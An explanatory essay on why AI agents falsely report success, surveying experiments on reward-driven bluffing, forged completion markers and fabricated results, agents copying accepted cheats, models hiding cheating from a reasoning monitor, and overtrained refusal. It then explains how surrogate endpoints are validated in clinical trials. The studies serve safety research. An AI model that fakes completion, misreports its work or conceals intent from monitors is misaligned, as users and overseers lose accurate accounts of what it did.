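When the developer added three other links above "Logout", the failure did not occur in any of the 26 runs. The link's position at the top of the page evidently contributed to the extra click, but it cannot explain why the agent then treated "Login" as proof of success. The test was small, and the result is hard to repeat because the provider has since withdrawn the older model that was tested.

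The airline experiment gives stronger evidence of the same problem in newer models. In 17 runs, the agent saw the unchanged reservation and still relied on the false "success", and in 14 of those it still maintained at the end that the change had worked. When the agent had already claimed success before seeing the record, it withdrew the claim in 26 of 27 runs.

Even a direct warning may not help an agent finish its task. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) added a warning to tool results that looked wrong, along with a list of other tools the agent could try. The share of tasks completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, agents given the warning without the list did no better than agents given no warning. The study measured task completion, not honest reporting, but an agent that knows a result is wrong can report the failure even if it can't fix it. If it claims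 success despite that evidence, the cause must be something other than missing information, possibly training that rewards confident reports.

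## Does training reward the claim instead of the effect?

In the airline experiment, some agents read a reservation that had not changed and still claimed they had changed it. Their training may be part of the reason. Developers train agents by scoring their work and reinforcing the behavior that scores well. If a convincing report of a refund scores as well as an actual refund, training will reinforce both.

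### How a false claim earns a reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of mostly human writing, a stage known as pretraining. In *reinforcement learning*, a later stage, it learns from scores:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
2. A grader scores each attempt. The grader can be a program, a person or another language model, and it may see only a test result, a saved file or the agent's final message.
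3. The training software compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose an agent in training attempts a refund four times, and the grader reads only the final message. Two refunds go through and score 1 point each. The third fails, but the agent writes "Your refund has been processed" and also scores 1. The fourth fails, and the agent admits it and scores 0. The average is 0.75, so the false claim scores 0.25 above average and the admission 0.75 below. The next training update makes the false claim more likely and the admission less likely, although the customer got no refund in either case.

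Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents could learn to overclaim because training rewards the claim along with the work. Training often assigns one score to a whole run, so the closing report of success gets the same credit as the work before it. On easy tasks, an agent that reports success has usually done the work, so it is never trained to distinguish the two. On tedious tasks, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming it is done. They did not test this explanation, but they point out that OpenAI attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

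### A small model of the incentive

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the incentive depends on. An agent has requested a refund and doesn't know whether the refund exists. A true claim of success earns 1 point, and the other quantities are:

- *p*, the probability that the refund exists
- *q*, the probability that the grader passes a false claim
- *c*, the penalty for a false claim that the grader catches
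- *h*, the reward for an honest "not confirmed"
- *k*, the cost of checking, such as extra tool calls

Claiming success without checking pays, on average,

p + (1 − p)(q − (1 − q)c).

The first term covers the cases where the refund exists. In the remaining cases, the false claim earns 1 point with probability q and loses c points with probability 1 − q. Checking first and reporting the result honestly pays

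p + (1 − p)h − k.

The agent can also write "not confirmed" without looking, which pays h.

| Illustrative setting | Claim without checking | Check, then report honestly | "Not confirmed" without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, q = 0.5, c = 0, h = 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 − k | 0 |
| p = 0.6, q = 0.5, c = 3, h = 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.72 − k | 0.30 |
| p = 0.6, q = 1, c = 3, h = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.72 − k | 0.30 |
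| p = 0.95, q = 0.5, c = 3, h = 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.965 − k | 0.30 |
| p = 0.6, q = 0.5, c = 3, h = 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.96 − k | 0.90 |

With no penalty and no reward for honesty, claiming wins even if checking is free. Adding both makes checking the better choice as long as it costs less than 0.42 points. Above that, the agent does better to write "not confirmed" without looking. In general, checking beats a blind claim when

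(1 − p)(h + (1 − q)c − q) > k.

A penalty works only if the grader catches some false claims. When q = 1, the term with c disappears, so no penalty has any effect. The gain from checking also shrinks as the agent gets better at its job, from 0.52 points at p = 0.6 to 0.065 at p = 0.95. Training can therefore teach a highly capable agent to skip the check, which leaves its rare failures unnoticed. If the reward for honesty is too high, as in the last row, and a check deducts more than 0.06 points, the agent scores highest by never confirming anything.

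### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. This corresponds to the table's first row, where c and h are both zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which grades models' software repairs by running a set of tests.

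Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

That calculation assumes the grader catches every wrong answer. In the refund example with q = 0.5, a blind claim passes with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so its expected score is still positive under a 3-point penalty, even though the refund exists only 60% of the time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, in which the language models that grade some benchmarks may accept a confident wrong answer. The problem is probably worse for agents, because their graders often check only an intermediate state.

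The argument is about the best strategy for a test-taker, which a model may not learn. Researchers have to train models under different rewards to find out whether they learn it.

### Training models to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ran such an experiment with small models in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one task, the model judges whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input, and a program verifies that the function fails on it. If it answers "correct", it receives a fixed reward without any check, even when the function is buggy.

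Let b be the reward for the bluff, r the reward for a valid failing input, and s the share of the model's failing inputs that are valid before training. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives if

s × r > b.

The researchers tested this in seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if it gave the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. No run collapsed when the honest attempt earned more reward on average. In six of the seven set-ups, they found a lower reward at which every run collapsed. The predicted threshold was not exact, since some runs stayed honest slightly below it.

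A control experiment shows why those runs survived. The researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with the real checker survived, so the accuracy of a reward matters as well as its size. The real checker rewards only valid evidence, so the model gets better at producing it, and honest work can come to earn more reward than bluffing before bluffing has replaced it.

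The logic-puzzle models still had the information they needed. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate puzzles where the bluff was false from those where the same answer was true. In all ten collapsed models tested, the probe still separated them well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But training had shifted the internal signal, so with its original cutoff the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles where the bluff was false.

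This is good evidence that a reward can teach a model to give answers that contradict its own internal activity. It doesn't show how often commercial training does so, because the researchers deliberately rewarded an unverified answer and their models gave verdicts on short problems instead of acting through tools.

### Rewards that ignore the report

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) mainly used an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines four numbers to reach a target. They taught a small model to admit failed attempts, then trained it with a reward only for solving the puzzle, not for admitting failure.

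They repeated this training 20 times. The resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. In the other failures, the model either didn't mention the failure or presented its wrong answer as correct. The models falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures in these runs, and in 2% to 59% of failures in runs with a larger model.

Tiny differences between training runs changed how often a model admitted its failures. When the researchers kept the data and random seed the same and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, the share admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. So a developer who finds honest reports after one training run can't assume that repeating the procedure will produce them again.

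On average, training reduced honesty only slightly. The starting model admitted 68% of its failures, and the trained models admitted 63%. Ten runs ended above the starting level and ten below. The incentive model would predict roughly this. The grader checked the puzzle's answer, so neither a false claim of success nor an admission of failure earned anything extra. Reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably teach false claims, but when the reward doesn't depend on the report, whether the report is honest can be largely a matter of chance.

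The reward slightly discouraged models from admitting failure. A model admits failure only in attempts that failed, and these score below average, so training discourages the admission along with the mistake. The researchers found this bias in all 517 relevant groups of attempts. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from this bias raised the share of failures admitted by 19 percentage points. Larger follow-ups did not show that shielding made the results reliably more consistent, so the bias cannot explain most of the variation.

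### Forged evidence in agent tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing files. The test environments had the kinds of openings for shortcuts that common test systems leave, and hidden checks recomputed the results. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

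In the most common category, which made up 31% of exploits, agents skipped required steps and hid the gap, for example by forging completion markers or inventing intermediate files. In one run, an agent that was supposed to train and evaluate a prediction model made up plausible scores and saved an empty file in place of the trained model. The submission passed every visible check. A forged marker is both a reward hack and a false completion signal, because any later software that reads it will treat the step as done.

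DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share the same architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9% of runs and V3 in 0.6%, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks. Because the models differ in their entire later training, Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association, not a clean test of cause. OpenAI's and Google's more reasoning-focused models also used exploits more often than the companies' other models, though the models may also have differed in ability.

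Exploits became much more common once jobs reached five steps. The fifth step was the first where the hidden checks used criteria the agent could not test itself. This fits the incentive model, in which an agent has more to gain from a claim that looks right when it has no practical way to check.

### Copying what a check accepts

Even without further training, an agent's behaviour can also depend on what a check accepts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and only code that broke the instructions could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

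When teams shared a record of their work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

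An accepted cheat gives an agent both a working method and apparent permission to use it. To separate the two, Vaid kept the code the same and changed its label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was included that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Apparent permission also increased cheating when agents had no method to copy. When agents working alone read that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

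However, although an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem in the same conversation (70%) than agents that had started with an empty record (32%). The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

These experiments show that one mistaken "accepted" can lead other agents to pass the same check dishonestly, but not how the models acquired this tendency, since their weights never changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that cheating could mislead users where success is hard to verify.

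### Imitation, effort and approval

Agents might also claim success because people usually do. Human writing about work probably contains far more announcements of finished jobs than of unfinished ones, and a model that imitated it would end with "All done" whether or not the job was finished. Imitation alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, used fewer exploits than R1-Zero, or why changing the reward led the same starting model to report honestly in one run and bluff in another. But the habit could begin with imitation and grow stronger through rewards. Counting a model's false reports before and after reinforcement learning would help settle this. Feng and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but they had first taught their models to admit failure.

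Training models to save effort is another possible cause. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that developers train models to avoid using too much computing power, and that this goal can conflict with users' instructions. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, says that human graders favoured long answers, that developers then trained models to be brief to control costs, and that pushing too hard for brevity makes models do less than the user asked. In one case the article recounts, Claude Code reported that it had gone through 80 files but had opened only 11.

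Thaman found more exploits on harder versions of the tasks, where a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. None of the 13 models used fewer exploits on these versions, and o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. This is consistent with agents avoiding extra work, but the harder versions also had tighter limits and more hidden checks, which probably made an honest attempt less likely to succeed, so the agents may have been avoiding a low score instead.

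The experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov and by Vaid separate the two better. The researchers kept the task the same and changed only the reward or the label, and the agents' behaviour changed considerably. Effort also explains skipped work better than it explains a false report. An agent that opens 11 files could write "I opened 11 of the 80 files" as easily as "I checked all 80". If it writes the second sentence, the reason must be something other than the effort of reading.

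That could be a wish to please the user, or more precisely, the result of training on people's preferences. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained to predict their ratings inherit this bias. The incentive is the same when the grader is a person, since a rater who can't see the bank account may approve a false claim because it sounds complete. Bottman and Oblomkov's rewards came from programs, so bluffing didn't require human approval during that training. A direct test would keep the grader fixed and vary how much the user seems to want good news.

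### Rewarding honest reports

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes how the company trained its coding agent Codex to admit failure. In early tests, Codex often claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist. OpenAI created training tasks with missing files and other obstacles, penalised results that did not match the agent's actions, and rewarded correct acknowledgements of what was missing or uncertain. In the incentive model, these changes raised both c and h. The share of test cases in which Codex correctly stated that it couldn't complete the task rose from 15% to 85%.

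This is a large improvement, but the test cases were artificial and probably resembled the training tasks. An agent that always gave up would also score 100% on tasks it can't complete, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the trained model wrongly declared a possible task impossible.

Other experiments show that this drawback can be serious. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a model 1 point for a correct answer to a school mathematics problem, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model answered about 70% of the problems correctly. With a penalty of about 3 points it kept answering, but with about 9 points it came to say "I don't know" to most problems, including ones it could have solved. In the programming task, a very high reward for finding bugs had a similar effect. The share of correct programs that the models called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one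 model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

Moderate rewards can avoid the worst of this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Bottman and Oblomkov started with a large reward for verified honest work and then reduced it. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for models that received the lower reward from the start.

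Timing also matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model still does occasionally. In their programming experiments, Feng and colleagues found that a reward could increase or restore admissions of failure while the model still produced some, but had no effect once the model had stopped producing them. A developer who adds the reward late may therefore have to use examples to teach the model to admit failure again.

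Feng and colleagues also tried to preserve honest reporting without rewarding it. In failed attempts, they penalised the model for drifting from its starting behaviour. For the larger model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, unacknowledged failures fell from 21% to 2%, and the share of puzzles solved rose by about 7 percentage points. For the smaller model, the penalty made admission rates more consistent but lowered performance, by about 8 points on a route-finding task. This method can only preserve honesty that the starting model already has.

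Penalties can also teach a model to hide its conduct. Vaid cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, who added a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in their reasoning. In terms of the incentive model, training meant to raise c had also raised q.

All of these methods need a grader with better evidence than the agent's own message. The grader can compute the answer to a puzzle, but for a refund it usually has only a database record. If the grader rewards "Your money has arrived" whenever the database lists the refund as processed, it trains the agent to report an intermediate step as the real-world outcome, even if the grader catches every claim that the database contradicts.

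## What must be shown before a surrogate endpoint can replace the outcome?

A grader that rewards an agent for a database record is using the record as a surrogate. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024), between 17% and 78% of medical trials also use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition of a surrogate. A trial that measures blood pressure can be much smaller and shorter than one that counts heart attacks.

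In a drug trial, Z is the treatment (1 for patients who get the new drug, 0 for the control group), S is the surrogate, such as whether a tumour shrinks, and T is the target outcome, such as death. The trial assigns patients at random, so a difference in T between the two groups (the "arms" of the trial) beyond random variation is an effect of the drug. If the trial measures only S, researchers have to infer the effect on T.

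A surrogate's correlation with the target outcome, which researchers often cite in its defence, does not show that improving the surrogate will improve the outcome. For example, cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than other patients, but *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) gives two possible explanations. The shrinkage may have prolonged their lives, or the tumours may have shrunk mainly in patients who were already stronger and would have lived longer anyway. If the second explanation is right, a drug that shrinks more tumours may not prolong anyone's life.

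### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter standard. A trial normally tests the null hypothesis that the treatment has no effect. Under Prentice's definition, a measure S is a surrogate for an outcome T if a valid test of "no effect on S" is also a valid test of "no effect on T". The definition covers only whether an effect exists, because a standard that also covered its size would be much harder to apply.

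Two conditions make the definition usable:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

Under the first condition, patients with the same value of S have the same risk of death in both arms, so the treatment can affect T only through S. Under the second, S carries some information about T. Prentice wrote the conditions in terms of death rates over time, where S is the surrogate's whole history up to each time.

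If both conditions hold and the drug leaves S unchanged, it must also leave T unchanged, so any drug that affects T must also affect S. Concluding that any drug that affects S must also affect T requires one more assumption, because a drug might move some patients to a safer level of S and others to a more dangerous one, with no net change in deaths. Prentice assumes that such exact cancellation does not occur, and he considers this assumption usually harmless but in need of justification.

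Suppose a cancer drug raises the share of patients who respond from 40% to 60%. The table compares it with a second drug that works equally well on tumours but whose toxicity adds 5 percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

| | Control | Safe drug | Toxic drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who respond | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Deaths among responders | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Deaths among other patients | 30% | 30% | 35% |
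| Deaths overall | 22% | 18% | 23% |

In the control arm, deaths are 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. With the safe drug, they fall to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%, entirely because more patients respond. The toxic drug produces the same number of responders as the safe drug, but deaths rise to 23%. Measuring only response would therefore not distinguish the two drugs. The correlation between response and survival would not reveal the problem either, because responders die 20 percentage points less often than other patients in all three columns. The toxic drug does fail Prentice's first condition, because responders who take it die more often than responders in the control arm.

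A treatment can also be more effective than the surrogate suggests if it works in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Fleming and Powers describe a trial of interferon in chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder. The drug reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the killing of bacteria, a laboratory measure that the trial's designers had seriously considered as the primary outcome. If they had chosen it, they would probably have concluded that the drug didn't work.

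A surrogate is valid only for particular treatment comparisons. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease when comparing two blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to do so when comparing cholesterol drugs.

Even for one kind of treatment, it can be hard to define a suitable surrogate. Prentice considers using "advanced" breast cancer in place of death from breast cancer in trials of mammography. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it excludes are almost never fatal. It must also be narrow enough that, once a woman has an advanced cancer, her risk of dying is the same whether or not she had been screened. A broader definition would include more of the tumours that screening finds early enough to treat, so meeting the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

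### Testing the criteria

In practice, researchers often check four things, which Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, list as a treatment effect on S, a treatment effect on T, an effect of S on T, and full mediation, meaning that the whole effect on T passes through S. To check mediation, they fit an equation such as

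T = μ + β_S Z + γS + error.

The coefficient β_S is the treatment effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, and it should be zero.

A trial can easily miss a remaining effect. With 200 patients in each arm, the toxic drug's 5 extra deaths per 100 would be statistically significant only about one time in four. Otherwise, a researcher might conclude that response captures the whole effect. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for screening thousands of markers, such as the activity of individual genes. The method instead treats each marker as invalid unless the data show that the treatment's effects on the marker and on the target outcome, put on a common scale, differ by less than a margin set in advance.

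The surrogate, S, occurs after treatment, which creates another problem that a larger trial doesn't solve. The trial randomizes who gets the drug but not who responds, so responders in one arm may differ from responders in the other. Suppose half the patients are robust and half are frail, and the drug affects deaths only by making more frail patients respond. The responders in the treated arm would then include a larger share of frail patients than the responders in the control arm.

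| | Robust patients | Frail patients |
|---|---|---|
| Respond without the drug | 80% | 0% |
| Respond with the drug | 80% | 40% |
| Deaths among responders | 10% | 30% |
| Deaths among other patients | 20% | 40% |

Without the drug, all responders are robust and 10% of them die. With it, a third of responders are frail and about 17% of responders die. Prentice's condition fails, and the drug appears to harm responders directly, although it harms nobody and lowers overall deaths from 26% to 24%. Frailty is a confounder because it influences both S and T. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out that full mediation guarantees the statistical condition only if there is no such confounding. Researchers can adjust for frailty if they have measured it, but they can't rule out confounding by traits they haven't measured.

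Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many surrogates would meet the standard. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group but not the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to bring its full benefit and may never undo earlier damage. Two people with the same cholesterol today would then have different risks if one person's had been high for longer.

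### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates capture an effect completely, so a natural next step is to measure how much they capture. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, trace the best-known measure to work by Freedman and colleagues in 1992. If β is the total effect of treatment on T and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for S, the proportion of treatment effect explained is

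PTE = 1 − β_S / β.

For the safe drug, β is 4 fewer deaths per 100 patients and β_S is zero, so the proportion is 100%. If the drug prevented another 4 deaths per 100 by a route other than response, the proportion would be 50%. These values look sensible, but the measure becomes unreliable when one route prevents deaths and the other causes them.

| Deaths per 100 caused or prevented by other routes | Total effect on deaths per 100 | Proportion explained |
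|---|---|---|
| 4 prevented | 8 fewer | 50% |
| None | 4 fewer | 100% |
| 2 caused | 2 fewer | 200% |
| 3 caused | 1 fewer | 400% |
| 4 caused | No change | Undefined |
| 5 caused | 1 more | −400% |

In every row, the extra responses prevent 4 deaths per 100. Only the toxicity changes, yet as it rises from 3 points to 5, the "proportion" goes from 400% to −400%. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) also warns that the measure can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, where it makes no sense as a proportion.

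The estimate is also unstable, even when the true value is reasonable, because it divides by a total effect that is often small and uncertain. If the safe drug's trial had 2,000 patients in each arm, the 95% confidence interval around the true 100% would still run from roughly 45% to 155%. We couldn't tell whether response explains half of the benefit or whether the drug also does considerable harm that response doesn't capture.

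*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) proposed replacing the proportion with two quantities. The adjusted association is the correlation between S and T among patients, after adjusting for treatment. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on T divided by its effect on S. For the safe drug, the relative effect is −4/20, or one fewer death for every five extra responders. If a new drug produced 10 extra responders per 100 patients, one could predict 2 fewer deaths if the ratio stayed the same. A single trial gives only one ratio, so it can't show whether the ratio is stable.

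### Principal stratification

Frangakis and Rubin (2002) approached the problem of comparing unlike responders differently, by imagining each patient's result both with and without the drug. S(0) is the surrogate value the patient would have without the drug and S(1) the value with it, and T(0) and T(1) are the corresponding outcomes. Patients with the same pair of values S(0) and S(1) form a *principal stratum*. The drug can't move anyone between strata, because each stratum is defined by the surrogate values patients would have in both arms. It is therefore fair to compare treated and untreated patients within a stratum.

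If the drugs in the cancer example never prevent a response, and a patient's risk of death depends only on response and toxicity, the strata are as follows.

| Stratum | Share of patients | Effect of the safe drug on the risk of death | Effect of the toxic drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds with or without the drug | 40% | None | 5 points higher |
| Responds only with the drug | 20% | 20 points lower | 15 points lower |
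| Never responds | 40% | None | 5 points higher |

Frangakis and Rubin's main requirement is *causal necessity*, which means the treatment can affect T only in patients whose S it changes. The safe drug meets this requirement, but the toxic drug doesn't, because it raises the risk of death in the 80% of patients whose response it doesn't change. The drug for frail patients changes the risk of death only in the frail patients it causes to respond, so it meets the requirement even though it failed Prentice's condition.

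Causal necessity does not require that changes in S come with changes in T. Frangakis and Rubin therefore also asked that S predict T well in a future study that measures only S. Weir and Taylor call this property statistical generalizability. *Hard, harder, hardest* expresses a similar idea in terms of the strata. With a good surrogate, the treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome among patients whose S it leaves unchanged, and some effect among those whose S it changes.

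Nobody can see which stratum a patient belongs to. A patient who responds to the drug might also have responded without it, and researchers never observe what would have happened. Larger trials don't solve this. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* that randomisation reveals the distribution of results in each arm, but not how the same person's results with and without the drug are related. Researchers have to add assumptions that the data may not be able to confirm, such as the one above that the drug never prevents a response. Principal stratification is therefore more useful for defining a good surrogate than for proving that one exists.

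### Evidence from many trials

If the aim is to predict a drug's effect on T from its effect on S, the most direct evidence is a record of how well such predictions have worked in other trials. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues developed this meta-analytic approach in 2000. For each trial i, they estimated α_i, the effect on the surrogate, and β_i, the effect on the target outcome. They then distinguished two kinds of association, each with its own R², the share of variation that one quantity explains in another:

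- *R²_indiv* measures how well a patient's surrogate predicts the same patient's outcome.
- *R²_trial* measures how well a trial's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the target outcome. This is trial-level surrogacy.

A doctor who wants to know a patient's prognosis needs the individual association, while a regulator assessing a new drug needs the association between effects. One can be strong when the other is weak. Suppose a dozen cancer drugs raise the response rate by 10 to 30 percentage points, and their toxicity varies widely but is unrelated to how many tumours they shrink. In every trial, responders would die much less often than other patients, but the drug with the most responders might easily have the most deaths.

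Six invented trials show how to calculate trial-level surrogacy.

| Trial | Increase in response (points) | Deaths prevented per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 4 |
| 6 | 30 | 7 |

The line that best fits these points is

deaths prevented = −0.6 + 0.23 × increase in response,

and R²_trial is 0.81. By itself, this number doesn't tell a regulator what to do with a new drug. Weir and Taylor note that some have proposed fixed cut-offs for R², including Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, but they expect the right level to depend on context.

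The *surrogate threshold effect*, which Burzykowski and Buyse introduced in 2006, is more practical. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets one predict a benefit on the target outcome with a stated level of confidence. One finds it by drawing a 95% prediction interval around the line, which should contain the result of a new trial 95% of the time, and locating the point where the whole interval lies above zero. In the example, the line predicts some benefit once response rises by about 3 points, but the whole interval is above zero only once response rises by about 18. A drug that raised response by 12 points would probably save lives, but these six trials don't provide enough evidence to rely on that prediction. The calculation also assumes that the new trial measures the increase in response exactly, and allowing for error in that measurement would raise the threshold.

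A prediction interval is wider than a confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the average across trials. Hughes and colleagues recommend reporting prediction intervals because a surrogate is meant to predict the result of a new trial, which may differ from the average.

Researchers can test the predictions on finished trials. Bujkiewicz and colleagues hide the effect on the target outcome in one trial, predict it from that trial's surrogate and all the other trials, and check whether the true effect falls within the predicted interval. They repeat this for every trial. Very wide intervals pass this test easily, so their width matters as well as how often they contain the true effect.

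A convincing case for a surrogate can take a great deal of evidence. For blood pressure, an FDA advisory committee in June 2005 considered trials with a total of about 500,000 patients. According to Fleming and Powers, several classes of drug, including diuretics and beta-blockers, were analyzed separately because each might have different side effects that blood pressure does not reflect. Reductions in blood pressure predicted the drugs' effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly. So even one of the best-supported surrogates in medicine is much better for some outcomes than for others.

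Baker and Kramer point out in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) that researchers rarely have enough trials to use the meta-analytic method, and that differences between trials can make its predictions very imprecise. The method also assumes that the new treatment resembles the earlier ones. Six trials of chemotherapy would be weak evidence about a drug that shrinks tumours in a completely different way.

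### A perfect correlate can point the wrong way

Baker and Kramer show that even a perfect correlation within each arm of a trial is not enough to validate a surrogate. Suppose every patient's organ damage score is 0.1 times a blood marker in the control arm and 0.2 times the marker in the treated arm, so the correlation in each arm is 1. If the drug lowers the average marker from 50 to 30, average damage rises from 0.1 × 50 = 5 to 0.2 × 30 = 6. A researcher who knew only about the correlation and the fall in the marker would wrongly report a large improvement.

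Baker and Kramer use adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, to explain why the slope might change. Some adenomas are dangerous and others never become cancerous, but a trial that counts adenomas treats them alike. If ω is the share of people with an adenoma, π the share of those adenomas that are dangerous and φ the chance that a dangerous one becomes cancer, the cancer rate is

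ω × π × φ.

Suppose that 50% of the control group have an adenoma, 20% of the adenomas are dangerous, and 50% of the dangerous ones become cancer. The cancer rate is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%. A drug that prevents only harmless adenomas could reduce the share of people with an adenoma to 30%, but the cancer rate would still be 5% because just as many people would have dangerous ones. If the drug also raised the chance that a dangerous adenoma becomes cancer to 60%, the cancer rate would rise to 6% even though fewer people had adenomas. All the cancers in this example develop from adenomas, so knowing that a surrogate lies on the only path to the disease is not enough either.

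In both examples, the surrogate would give the right direction if the relationship between S and T were the same in both arms, which is Prentice's condition. It would also do so if researchers could predict each arm's relationship accurately from earlier studies, but Baker and Kramer think this is seldom possible. They add that even a surrogate that meets Prentice's condition can miss harms that appear after S is measured.

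### The surrogate paradox

The toxic cancer drug and the adenoma drug are examples of the *surrogate paradox*. If higher values of S and T are better, the paradox occurs when all three of these statements are true:

- The treatment improves the surrogate on average: E[S(1)] > E[S(0)].
- A higher surrogate goes with a better outcome.
- The treatment makes the outcome worse on average: E[T(1)] < E[T(0)].

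E stands for the average over all patients. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) uses a stronger version of the second statement, in which raising S causes T to improve on average. The paradox can still occur under this version, even if the treatment has no side effects and acts only through S. In the following invented example, the drug changes which patients respond.

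| | Type A (80% of patients) | Type B (20% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Respond without the drug | 20% | 60% |
| Respond with the drug | 60% | 20% |
| Gain in the chance of survival from responding | 5 points | 50 points |
| Effect of the drug on the chance of survival | 2 points higher | 20 points lower |

The share of all patients who respond rises from 28% to 52%, and responding improves survival in both types, by 14 points on average. But the drug adds responses mainly among patients who benefit little from responding and removes them among those who benefit most, so overall survival changes by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2.4 points. Multiplying the average effect on S by the average effect of S on T does not give the average effect on T.

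Three conditions together exclude the paradox. They go back to work by Wang and Taylor in 2002 and VanderWeele in 2013:

- *Monotonicity*: in each arm, patients with a higher S do at least as well on T, on average.
- *Dominance*: for every level s, treated patients are at least as likely as control patients to have an S above s.
- *No worse at the same S*: treated patients do at least as well on T, on average, as control patients with the same S.

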